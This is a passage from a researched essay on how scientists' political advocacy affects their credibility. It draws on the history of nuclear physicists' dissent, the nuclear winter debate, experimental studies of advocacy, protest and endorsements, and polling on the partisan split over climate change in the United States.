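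The outsiders also had institutions that lasted. They argued in public in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, edited by Eugene Rabinowitch, the Franck Report's principal author. The Federation of American Scientists lobbied Congress. The Pugwash conferences, which Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell founded in 1957, were more private. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War attended as individuals, but some also advised their governments. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts influenced both Soviet and American policy.

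Credit for the treaty is hard to divide. Fallout gave ordinary people a reason to care about testing, and the advisers supplied material for the negotiations. But the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also given both leaders a strong motive to settle. The treaty allowed underground tests, which avoided the dispute about detection and inspection that had occupied the scientists for years. Gronlund, who took part in later campaigns by physicists, may be inclined to rate their influence highly.

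### The end of the President's committee

The advisers began to lose influence in the White House before they opposed it in public. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told The Harvard Crimson that Lyndon Johnson came to office already at odds with the scientists. They had argued against his crash programme to send people into space, and later they disagreed with him about Vietnam. Wiesner said that after that estrangement they had to take the battle elsewhere.

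In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara brought the former presidential science advisers, and the past and present heads of Pentagon research, to see President Johnson about missile defence. All but one of them advised against building a system to shoot down incoming missiles. Johnson approved a limited one anyway. In announcing it, McNamara cited the scientists' opposition to a large system aimed at Soviet missiles, but did not mention that nearly all of them had opposed the limited system too. The physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974) give this account in *Advice and Dissent*. In an earlier article, von Hippel and Primack (1972) complained that the executive branch exploited its scientific advisers for political advantage while concealing much of what they had said.

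In March 1969 Killian, Kistiakowsky and other former advisers testified to Congress that an enemy could easily defeat the system and that building it might set off a new arms race. Richard Nixon, who had just become President, went ahead with a modified version. When senators asked for independent scientists who supported it, the Pentagon named eight. The committee invited four. Three testified, and none of them tried to rebut the technical objections.

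The dispute over the supersonic transport, a government-funded airliner meant to outpace the Anglo-French Concorde, involved Richard Garwin, a physicist on the President's own committee. Nixon commissioned two reviews of the plane in 1969. Both were unfavourable, and one, by a panel Garwin led, recommended ending government support. Nixon approved the airliner and kept Garwin's report secret. Garwin accepted invitations to testify in Congress in 1970 and told legislators that the plane would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together.

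Senator Barry Goldwater compared the opponents' methods to Nazi propaganda and said it was frightening that prominent scientists would lend their names to far-fetched possibilities. The Senate still voted 52 to 41 against funding the airliner in December 1970, and Congress ended the project a few months later. Primack and von Hippel think that Congress mainly wanted to spend the money on other things, and that expert testimony about the plane's poor economics settled the decision.

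Nixon's first science adviser, Lee DuBridge, took the opposite course from Garwin. He had opposed the airliner in private, but defended it after Nixon decided to back it, and told a congressman, "I am a soldier." Nixon replaced him within months. DuBridge's successor, Edward David, campaigned for the airliner. In the autumn of 1972 the members of the President's committee arrived to discuss how to improve their relations with Nixon, and learned that he was disbanding the committee. In January 1973 he announced that he was also abolishing the White House science office.

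A president could reasonably worry about confiding in an adviser who, like Garwin, might testify against him. *Remembering Richard Garwin* (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel, 2025) reports that Garwin always made clear he was speaking for himself. He compared himself to a lawyer with many clients, who may serve them all as long as he doesn't use one client's secrets on behalf of another. But lawyers generally may not work for both sides of the same dispute. Garwin's better argument was that few people understood these programmes, and that Congress had to vote on them too.

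Guyford Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation and inherited some of the committee's work, is the best witness to Nixon's motives. In *Tumult*, a chapter of his memoirs, Stever (2002) calls the advisers' public dissent an immediate reason for the closure and says the White House detested even the committee's name. But he thinks it simplistic to blame missile defence alone. The National Security Council had taken over much of the scientists' best work since the Kennedy years, their remaining subjects were less clear-cut, and successive presidents had lost confidence in them during the Vietnam War. Nixon's reorganisation also abolished two other White House bodies. Public dissent probably hastened the end of a committee that was already becoming less useful to the President.

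All the committee's members lost their access, including those who had kept quiet. William Shurcliff, a physicist who ran a citizens' group against the airliner in his spare time, relied entirely on public information and held no advisory post that Nixon could take away. Garwin later regained access. Bill Clinton appointed him to a panel on surplus plutonium in 1996, and Barack Obama's science office consulted him every other week.

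Physicists also kept their access to Congress, which had set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. When Ronald Reagan proposed a space-based missile defence in the 1980s, Ashton Carter, a physicist working for that office who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote one of the most influential critiques.

### Public trust

There is much less evidence on public opinion. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the public as generally supportive of the scientists but cites no poll. Harris surveys recorded a steep fall in confidence in the leaders of science between 1966 and the early 1970s, when the advisers were breaking with the White House. Confidence in the military, Congress and big business also fell in those years, so the physicists' advocacy is unlikely to have caused the decline.

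The General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, began measuring confidence in the scientific community in 1973. About 40% of respondents had a great deal of confidence in it, and the figure stayed near that level for decades. Neither series measured confidence in physicists separately, so a small loss of trust in them could have gone unnoticed. But the surveys show no loss of public confidence comparable to the loss of access when the White House office closed.

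### Nuclear winter

In 1983 a group of scientists took a different risk by publicising early results from a simple model. That October the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of Parade, a Sunday newspaper magazine, that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block the sun and cause deadly cold. The full study, by Richard Turco, Sagan and three colleagues, appeared in the journal Science in December. The group had shown its results to many other scientists at a private meeting that spring, but most of the profession heard the warning when the public did.

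Turco and colleagues had modelled a single column of air, with no winds to spread the smoke and no ocean to supply heat. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures over land fell to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons used against cities could produce severe cooling. The team acknowledged the model's simplifications and noted that the oceans would reduce the cooling near coasts. In Foreign Affairs that winter, Sagan used the results to argue for cutting nuclear arsenals below the level that might trigger a climatic catastrophe.

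The policy argument depended on the least certain part of the science. In 1986 the climate modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that included winds and the heat stored in the oceans. The cooling was milder and shorter, closer to an autumn than a winter, and they found no sharp threshold. They still thought that failed harvests could kill huge numbers of people in countries that no bomb had hit. Other critics attacked the motives of the nuclear winter researchers. The meteorologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in Nature that nuclear winter research had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity.

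Turco, Sagan and their colleagues replied in 1990 with a new review in Science that lowered their estimates of the cooling but defended their central finding. Later work has partly supported them. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model in which sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The simulated cooling after a large war was again severe and lasted for years. Scientists still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce and how much of it would reach the stratosphere.

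So the first figures were too precise, but the warning may have been justified. Sagan damaged his credibility more clearly in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do that, and he later listed the prediction among his mistakes.

Officials could accept that nuclear winter was possible and still reject Sagan's policy. In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), the historian Lawrence Badash describes how the Defense Department used the finding to defend the arms build-up already under way, arguing that it would prevent a nuclear war and therefore a nuclear winter.

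## What experiments find when scientists take political positions

Sagan was already a famous campaigner when his Kuwait forecast failed, so nobody can say how much of the damage to his credibility came from the campaigning. An experiment can isolate the effect of campaigning. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, show every group the same scientist, change only what the scientist says or does, and ask people how much they believe the scientist. Because the groups are random, a large difference between their answers probably comes from that change.

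Researchers often report the difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings spread around the average. Psychologists commonly call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

### Arguing for a policy

In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the most cited experiment on scientists' advocacy. In 2014, they had shown 1,235 American adults a short biography of an invented expert, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The biography made Wilson either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist of a local television station, according to IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*. The post promoted an interview he had given and came in six versions. In the mildest, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had reached 400 parts per million.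 In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, urged action without saying which, called for limits on emissions from coal-fired power plants, or called for more nuclear power plants.

Wilson was about equally credible in every version except the last, in which he supported nuclear power. Even that lowered his credibility only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, and the scientific community as a whole lost no measurable credibility. Kotcher's team concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate, as quoted in Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*.

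The team thought the nuclear result showed that which policy a scientist advocated mattered more than whether they advocated at all. The result fits poorly with the theory that people believe experts more when they take unexpected positions. Many environmentalists oppose nuclear power, so under that theory a climate scientist who supports it might gain credibility.

*Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the study in a commentary but warned scientists not to treat it as a "green light" to say or do anything without considering the consequences. Donner had earlier described advocacy as a continuum from statements of fact to judgements about which political tactics people should use, with the risk to the speaker rising along the way. Wilson's posts were some distance from the risky end. One of the experimenters explains in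 The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that participants rated all of Wilson's statements as more scientific than political, and that the team had not tested any partisan ones. Wilson was also an older white man, which may have given him more freedom than a scientist who does not fit the stereotype.

Later experiments focused more on which policy the scientist recommended. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues varied the topic (flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather) and whether the scientist offered only information, an uncontroversial proposal or a controversial one. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) summarise an experiment of this kind on climate. A scientist who wrote opinion articles suggesting education campaigns was more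 credible than one who only gave information, but this advantage disappeared when the scientist recommended regulations and mandates.

In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (2026), van Sebille, Weel and colleagues compared two of Pielke's roles, the science arbiter and the issue advocate. They wrote two versions of a real answer from a Dutch website where scientists reply to the public's questions about climate. In both, a fictional professor explained the benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants. He kept to the facts in the science arbiter's version, while in the issue advocate's version he also told everyone to get rid of their tiles, suggested financial aid for people who hesitated, and mentioned that he had removed his own.

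In January 2025, 996 Dutch adults each read one version and rated the author on nine traits. The advocate scored slightly higher, although the team had predicted no difference. Average scores for every version were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7, and the reported statistics imply a gap of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The advocate's lead was largest on sensitivity. The two authors scored similarly on expertise, competence and trustworthiness, so the result doesn't show that readers were more willing to believe the advocate's facts.

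Ratings also differed slightly by how much readers worried about climate change, which the average didn't show. Readers who worried little tended to rate the advocate below the arbiter, while those who worried a lot tended to rate the advocate higher. The advocate's readers were no more likely to feel urged to change their gardens.

This was an easy test for advocacy. Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, and nearly everyone rated the author highly, which left little room for higher ratings. The advocate's text was also longer and more personal than the arbiter's, yet fewer than 40% of its readers agreed that the author's personal views had shaped it.

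Van Sebille's team also describes two studies relevant to the difference between bias and dishonesty. In a 2021 survey by Cologna and colleagues, Americans and Germans rated a hypothetical climate scientist as less objective when the scientist engaged in advocacy, but not as less honest or trustworthy. In 2012, Rabinovich and colleagues found that a persuasive tone reduced trust in scientists only when it clashed with what the audience expected. Trust did not fall when the scientists were open about their motives. Both results support Pielke's view that open advocacy does less harm than stealth advocacy, though neither study tested what happens when someone exposes a hidden motive.

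### Joining a protest

Results vary more across experiments on protest than across those on policy advice. Friedman (2024) gave American college students a mock newspaper article about an environmental scientist. The students became more worried about climate change when the article said police had arrested the scientist at a protest, and the scientist lost no measurable credibility. But the students leaned left and mostly supported environmental action.

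Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, used a much larger and more varied sample of 2,856 Americans. Each read a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions only ordinary citizens protested, while in others an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest or joined it. The team published its hypotheses and methods before collecting data, so it could not choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

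Fraser's involvement did not reduce trust in environmental scientists generally. The data were 38 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. The evidence for no effect on trust in Fraser personally was much weaker, with a ratio of less than 2 to 1. Fraser's involvement also did not increase opposition to drilling or support for the activists, and readers with a chance of winning a $100 bonus did not pledge more of it to climate groups.

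This experiment compared a Fraser who endorsed a protest with one who joined it. Thürmer and colleagues point out that no participants read about a Fraser who stayed out of politics, so if both versions had lost credibility, the experiment would have missed the loss. They make the same complaint about Friedman's study, but it is less convincing there because, by their own description, Friedman included a scientist who only taught. Friedman's sympathetic sample may better explain that result.

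In their first experiment, Thürmer's team asked 491 Americans to read about two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and one who gave public talks and interviews and claimed to speak as a neutral expert. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent, at 5.44 out of 7 against 5.65 (a difference of 0.15 standard deviations), and slightly more hypocritical. They rated the two equally moral and agreed with both about equally.

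The second experiment, with 636 Americans, compared a scientist recently arrested for helping to block trains with one who only taught and did research.

| Rating | Activist | Non-activist | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (out of 7) | 5.42 | 6.24 | 0.63 |
| Integrity (out of 7) | 5.33 | 5.98 | 0.47 |
| Benevolence (out of 7) | 5.07 | 6.07 | 0.67 |
| Credibility of findings (out of 10) | 6.71 | 8.15 | 0.54 |
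| Trust in the scientist's field (out of 7) | 5.13 | 5.52 | 0.25 |

The arrest lowered the scientist's perceived expertise as much as their perceived benevolence, even though an arrest is not evidence of how well someone measures greenhouse gases. Hendriks and colleagues had found the same kind of spillover from scientific misconduct. Participants also said they were less likely to act on the issue after reading about the activist. Even self-described activists found the arrested scientist's findings less credible, though their trust in the field did not fall significantly.

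These figures probably overstate how much activism lowers a scientist's credibility. Participants rated both scientists, which prompted a comparison that people seldom make in ordinary life. The non-activist's description also included appealing qualities that the activist's lacked, such as openly answering students' questions and providing evidence-based information, and these may explain some of the gap. The activist was still rated fairly credible, scoring well above the middle of every scale.

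### Endorsing a candidate

In October 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for President, citing Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested how Americans reacted when they learned about the endorsement. Zhang recruited 4,260 people in the summer of 2021 and analysed the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump. Half read a summary of the endorsement with a screenshot from Nature's website, while the others read about the journal's new visual design.

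Learning of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in Nature as a well-informed adviser by 0.85 standard deviations and their trust in its impartiality by 0.63. It raised Biden supporters' trust in Nature's knowledge by only 0.11 and did not measurably change their trust in its impartiality.

Zhang then offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. The Delta variant was spreading quickly at the time. Participants could choose Nature, the Mayo Clinic (a well-known American hospital group), news websites, any combination of these, or nothing. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had not heard about the endorsement asked for Nature's article, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had. This shows that the distrust affected what people chose to read, as well as what they told a survey. It doesn't prove that they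 ended up less informed, because they could still get the information elsewhere.

The endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to see American scientists in general as informed (a drop of 0.13 standard deviations) or unbiased (0.16). It changed almost nobody's mind. Zhang found no reliable change in whether people thought Biden would handle the pandemic better or make better use of science, even though the editorial had stressed both subjects.

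The loss of trust did not extend to every statement attributed to Nature. Zhang showed participants a statement, attributed to the journal, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and reminded half of them about the endorsement. The reminder had no significant effect on whether they believed the statement. Perhaps Trump supporters limited their distrust to subjects close to the election, or their views on climate were already too firm to change.

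Zhang also asked people beforehand whether they thought Nature had endorsed anyone. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure of one. This fits with people learning something new about the journal. If the message had only put them in a partisan mood, it should have affected both groups about equally.

The experiment shows how an endorsement affects people who learn of it. It does not measure the total effect on the country, since many Americans never heard about the endorsement. Zhang also did not check later whether participants' distrust lasted. Nature is unusually famous, so an endorsement by an obscure journal might do less harm to other scientists. The experiment did not test an editorial that criticised Trump without endorsing Biden, which might have done as much damage.

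There is less evidence on mass demonstrations. In April 2017 scientists and their supporters held the March for Science in many cities. The organisers presented it as nonpartisan, but The Conversation had warned that its resemblance to anti-Trump marches might make it look partisan. The political scientist Matthew Motta surveyed Americans just before and after the march. Liberals' attitudes to scientists became more positive and conservatives' became more negative, although attitudes to scientific research did not polarise. Motta's study has the advantage of measuring responses to a real event and its news coverage. But he had no comparable group unexposed to the march, so something else in the news that month could have contributed to the change.

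### Showing a party preference online

Most scientists who reveal their politics do it less formally than Nature did. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, analysed the Twitter posts of about 98,000 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate policy, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users. The academics' posts about research were more neutral than their other posts.

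To measure the effect on credibility, the team showed 1,704 Americans five invented scientists who differed in gender, field, seniority, university and politics. A short Twitter biography and a real, widely shared tweet conveyed each scientist's politics. Respondents rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. The table gives the differences in ratings from the politically neutral scientist.

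| Scientist's apparent politics | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | about the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | about the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Respondents were also 42% less willing to read an opinion article by the strong Republican and 11% less willing to read one by the strong Democrat. The team repeated the experiment with 2,000 new respondents and got nearly the same results. Alabrese and colleagues report the same overall pattern in a 2025 version of the paper.

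Much of the difference between the parties comes from Democratic respondents, who penalised the strong Republican more than twice as heavily as Republican respondents penalised the strong Democrat. Republican respondents also marked down the strong Republican, while Democratic respondents did not mark down their own side. This doesn't establish that Democrats are less tolerant, because the tweets covered different subjects. The strong Republican's tweet seems to have been about medicine, so some respondents may have objected to what it said about medicine rather than to the scientist's party.

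A smaller experiment with 135 journalists from several countries avoided that problem by using only the biographies. The journalists rated the strong Republican 33% less credible than the neutral scientist and were 40% less willing to feature the Republican's article in a newsletter. The penalties for the strong Democrat were 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. About 62% of the journalists were liberal, which explains part of this difference. But liberal journalists also penalised the Republican more (42% to 56%, depending on the measure) than conservative journalists penalised the Democrat (18% to 28%). Differences between the tweets therefore cannot explain all of the inequality, although so few conservatives took part that the size of the gap is uncertain. If these journalists are typical, a Republican scientist would also have more trouble reaching the public.

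Another experiment was designed to separate the effect of expressing a political allegiance from the effect of sharing politically sensitive research. Respondents read about an economist who, in one version, posted about economic theory and, in another, about a new study that found certain policies harmed migrants' health. Republicans rated the economist 12% less credible when the post was about the migration study, even though the economist had expressed no political allegiance. Adding "advocate for equality" to the economist's biography lowered their ratings by about another 5%, while adding "proud patriot" instead raised them by about 5%. Democrats rated the economist 8.6% more credible when the post was about the migration study, but this gain disappeared if the biography said "proud patriot".

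So most of the loss among Republicans came from the research topic rather than the political label. This fits Gentzkow and colleagues' theory, in which an unwelcome finding can reduce trust in scientists even if they do not campaign.

Scientists seem to overestimate how much trust they lose by posting about politics. Alabrese's team told 128 of them how much respondents trusted scientists who kept their politics off social media, and asked them to guess the figure for those who posted about politics. On average they predicted a 30% loss of trust, but the measured loss was about 17%.

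### What makes the cost larger or smaller

Zhang argues that the results fit Donner's continuum, with little harm to credibility from supporting a policy and much more from supporting a candidate. This is plausible, but none of these experiments compared a policy statement with an endorsement by the same speaker, and they differed in many other ways. Kotcher's team tested an invented individual in 2014 and found almost no change in credibility on average, while Zhang tested a famous institution in 2021 and reported separate results for each candidate's supporters. In Alabrese's experiment with the economist, the topic harmed credibility more than the political label did, though the label, "advocate for equality", is a much weaker signal than an endorsement.

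How scientists advocate also seems to matter. Dablander's team cites work by Post and Bienzeisler that distinguishes an honest broker from an "epistocrat", someone who treats expert knowledge as settling the political decision. Thürmer and colleagues think scientists can limit the damage by acting as honest brokers, or by protesting explicitly as private citizens. Their experiments did not test whether protesting as private citizens helps.

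Scientists who express political opinions only within their own field may still lose credibility with people who dislike those opinions, though many believe that staying within their field protects them. The scientists Alabrese's team surveyed thought it acceptable to express political opinions on subjects they had studied, but inappropriate on others. The public may not make this distinction. In the main experiment, scientists who tweeted about their own discipline were no more credible than those who tweeted about another. The team had not designed the experiment to test this, and participants may have paid little attention to the one-line description of each scientist's field. But the economist was discussing their own research and still lost credibility with Republicans.

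Audiences that already have doubts usually react worst. In the second experiment by Thürmer's team, the harm was greatest among people who leaned right, had little trust in science or did little for the environment. These are also the people whose support a climate campaigner most needs to win. Dablander's team, the exception, found no sign that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a scientist's involvement in a protest. A scientist's opponents may also have little trust in the scientist to begin with. The Conversation reports that in Kotcher's study, conservatives found Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he advocated.

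In these studies, scientists who take a political position gain little or no credibility among people who agree with them, although simple discounting for bias would predict a gain. This leaves little to offset their losses among opponents. One possible reason is that supporters already assumed scientists agreed with them, and so learned nothing new. In Zhang's data, Biden supporters who had not expected Nature's endorsement seemed to gain more trust in the journal's knowledge than those who had. That would fit this explanation, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on.

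Taking a political position sometimes damages trust in other scientists, but less than it damages trust in the speaker. In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters' loss of trust in American scientists was 15% to 25% as large as their loss of trust in Nature. In the arrest experiment by Thürmer's team, the harm to the scientist's field was about 40% as large as the harm to the scientist's perceived expertise. Kotcher's and Dablander's teams found no harm to other scientists. Such harm may therefore depend on a conspicuous act, such as an endorsement or an arrest.

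### How much weight the results can bear

Kotcher's result is good evidence that the mild forms of advocacy he tested don't cause a large loss of credibility, but his study could easily have missed a small one. If its 1,235 participants were divided evenly among six posts, about 206 people read each one. With groups of that size, a comparison between two posts would usually detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. It would have only about a one in three chance of detecting a loss of 0.15, which is what Thürmer's team measured for ordinary activism.

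Dablander's sample was large enough to detect fairly small effects, but some readers may have overlooked the scientist. When participants summarised the article, only 29% of those who had read about Fraser mentioned a scientist joining or endorsing the protest. Every version also included scientific background on the need to limit warming, so one more scientist may have seemed unimportant.

Using invented speakers may also make the measured effect larger or smaller than it would be for real scientists. Participants know nothing about Dave Wilson except what the experimenters tell them, so a single post can weigh heavily in their judgement. One political comment might matter less if it came from a real scientist with a long record that people remember. But a real scientist also has opponents, who could make the comment more damaging. Participants read Wilson's own description of his interview,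 without any hostile commentary. Conservative media widely reported the journals' endorsements in 2020, so many Trump supporters may have learned about them from people who wanted to discredit the journals.

All these experiments measured reactions to at most a handful of short texts, usually within minutes. Real audiences hear from scientists for years. They may stop minding advocacy as they get used to it, or small losses of credibility may add up until people regard the whole field as partisan. Zhang's finding about surprise suggests that each further endorsement by the same journal would damage its credibility less, because it would already have lost its reputation for neutrality and fewer readers would be surprised.

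Most of the participants were Americans, who are unusually divided over science. Dablander's team cites a study of several countries (Younger-Khan et al., 2024) in which activism raised scientists' credibility in some and lowered it in none. The loss of credibility found among Americans may not occur elsewhere, particularly in countries where the main parties agree about the science.

The experiments also measure the harms of advocacy better than its benefits. Several tested whether advocacy persuaded the public, and it generally did not, although Friedman's students became more worried. But campaigners often have other aims. Thürmer's team acknowledges that a protest may attract news coverage, recruit members or put pressure on decision makers even if it annoys most people who hear about it. None of these experiments measured whether a scientist's advocacy changed a law.

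This gap makes it hard to turn the findings into a rule. *Science shouldn't be political* (2026) concludes that scientists should generally avoid political involvement, except in rare cases where the benefit to science exceeds the loss of public trust. The experiments give rough estimates of the loss of trust in a few situations, but they don't estimate the benefit. The paper's test also counts only benefits to science, while a scientist who warns about a dangerous chemical in drinking water is usually trying to help the people who drink it.

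The experiments also do not test whether scientists who take political positions lose standing with policymakers, which was one of the losses the nuclear physicists suffered. The participants were members of the public and, in one case, journalists. Ministers, legislators and officials may care less about an adviser's impartiality than about whether the adviser will oppose them in public.

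## Climate scientists: how a scientific question became a party question

American pollsters began asking about the greenhouse effect in the early 1980s. Unlike the experiments, their surveys record what the public believed over decades in which some scientists campaigned and opponents answered them.

Few scientists campaigned at first. Most preferred to do research and answer officials' questions on government panels, according to *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2025), part of Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics. One said that "once you start getting in the political arena", you "lose credibility". In 1977 a National Academy of Sciences panel warned that the world might warm by 6°C by the middle of the next century, but Weart notes that it gave no concrete advice on energy policy.

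A minority of climate scientists thought governments would act too late unless someone alarmed the public. They learned to give reporters short, quotable sentences, which disgusted some of their colleagues. Stephen Schneider, one of the modellers who had corrected the first nuclear winter estimates, admitted that it was hard "to find the balance between being effective and being honest", because a twenty-second television spot left no time for caveats.

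### Hansen's testimony and the first treaty

James Hansen, who ran a NASA climate institute, testified to Congress in November 1987, and reporters hardly noticed. He suggested to the staff of Senator Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, that the hearing might have gone better in hot weather. The next hearing was on 23 June 1988, during a drought, and the temperature in Washington reached a record for the date. Hansen told the senators he was 99% confident that a long-term warming trend was under way, and that he strongly suspected the greenhouse effect was the cause. Some reporters wrongly thought he was almost certain that the greenhouse effect had caused the drought.

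The number of American newspaper articles on global warming rose tenfold that year, and members of Congress introduced some 32 climate bills. In September, 58% of Americans recalled hearing of the greenhouse effect, up from 38% in 1981. Hansen had gained public and political attention but lost some standing among scientists, several of whom publicly rebuked him. AIP attributes their anger more to his combative tone and the coverage that followed than to what he had said.

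Governments also wanted advice they could control more closely. In 1988 they set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with strong backing from the Reagan administration. AIP recounts that at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 they promised to avoid "dangerous climate change". George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed the Rio convention for the United States, and the Senate approved it without recording how each member voted.

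### When the parties divided

In the 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want more environmental spending. General Social Survey data in AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* show that this gap closed during the 1980s and reopened in the 1990s, mainly because Republican support fell. So the parties were closest on the environment at about the time Hansen testified.

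Belief in warming itself divided later. Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 when the effects of global warming will begin. The table gives the percentage who answered that they already had, in November 1997 and in March of the later years. The figures up to 2016 come from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and the latest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

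| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| 2001 | 61 | 49 | 12 |
| 2005 | 64 | 41 | 23 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | 34 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 |
| 2016 | 75 | 41 | 34 |
| 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 |

Gallup now finds an even larger gap on the cause of warming. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human activity; by 2026, 90% and 28% did. A March 2026 Pew survey that worded the question differently found a 54-point gap, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*.

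The American public as a whole did not turn against climate science. In 2026, 64% attributed warming to human activity, slightly more than in 2001, and 44% worried about it a great deal, close to the record high. These national figures don't show most of what happened, because the two parties moved apart.

Other countries did not divide to the same extent. AI Impacts cites a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies that asked people whether they would change how they lived to help reduce the effects of climate change. The gap between left and right was almost twice as large in the United States as in any other country surveyed, and seven countries, including Britain, France and South Korea, had no significant gap.

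### What people heard from politicians

An elite cue is a position that a party leader or commentator takes and followers adopt. The best early evidence for its effect comes from the autumn of 1997, when Bill Clinton and Al Gore were promoting a climate treaty to be negotiated at Kyoto and many prominent Republicans were expressing doubt. In Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming*, Jon Krosnick, Penny Visser and Allyson Holbrook describe surveys of 688 Americans just before the debate and 725 others just after it. Overall belief barely changed, but the share of strong Democrats who thought the world had been warming rose from 72% to 86%, while the share of strong Republicans rose only from 68% to 69%. The gap between them grew from 4 points to 17. Belief in future warming changed mainly among strong Republicans, falling from 67% to 55%.

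Most of the change was among people who said they knew little about the subject. The gap between the parties on past warming grew from 1 point to 20 in this group, and from 9 to 11 among people who felt better informed. These groups were small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern is plausible because people without firm opinions would be expected to adopt a party's view.

Later research found that opinion on climate change split along party lines most strongly among people who followed politics. Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people divided by party only as they became familiar with cues from political elites. McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011) found that more educated Democrats were more likely to accept climate science,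 but that among Republicans the relationship was weaker or even reversed, a pattern that ignorance of the science cannot easily explain.

General hostility to science does not explain the party split over climate change well either. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that conservatives' news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change but was unrelated to their doubts about evolution. Conservatives seem to have got their views on climate from political news and their views on evolution from somewhere else, probably church.

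Republicans may have been reacting to Democrats as much as following their own leaders. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and compared it with an automated count of news content. Changes in scepticism tracked cues from party leaders, and tracked those from Democrats most closely, even among Republicans. An experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online gave further evidence that the cues affected scepticism. But Democrats talk about climate most when they have a bill to pass, which is also when industry spends most to stop it, so the two effects are hard to separate in the polling data, and the experiment doesn't solve that problem.

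Gore connected the issue to a party more than anyone else. As a congressman he had led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. As Vice President he flew to Kyoto to rescue the treaty talks, and in 2006 he released the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. Gallup's polls give only mixed support to the idea that the film drove Republicans away. Between 2005 and 2008 the share of Democrats who thought warming had begun rose by 12 points, while the Republican share hardly changed. Republicans did become less likely to blame human activity, but most of that drop came by March 2006, before the film opened.

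Jeffrey Heninger, who studied this history for the research group AI Impacts, thinks environmentalists could have prevented the division. In his *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, he argues that their worst mistake was to ally with Gore without also courting rising Republicans. Democrats then lost fights over two measures he considers badly designed. One was a 1993 energy tax, which covered nuclear and hydroelectric power as well as fossil fuels and gave exemptions to favoured industries. The other was the Kyoto treaty, which spared developing countries from limits even though the Senate had already voted unanimously against any such arrangement. Environmental groups later took liberal positions on unrelated issues. Heninger blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than environmentalists, but he concentrates on the choices activists control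 because he wants other movements, including AI safety, to learn from them.

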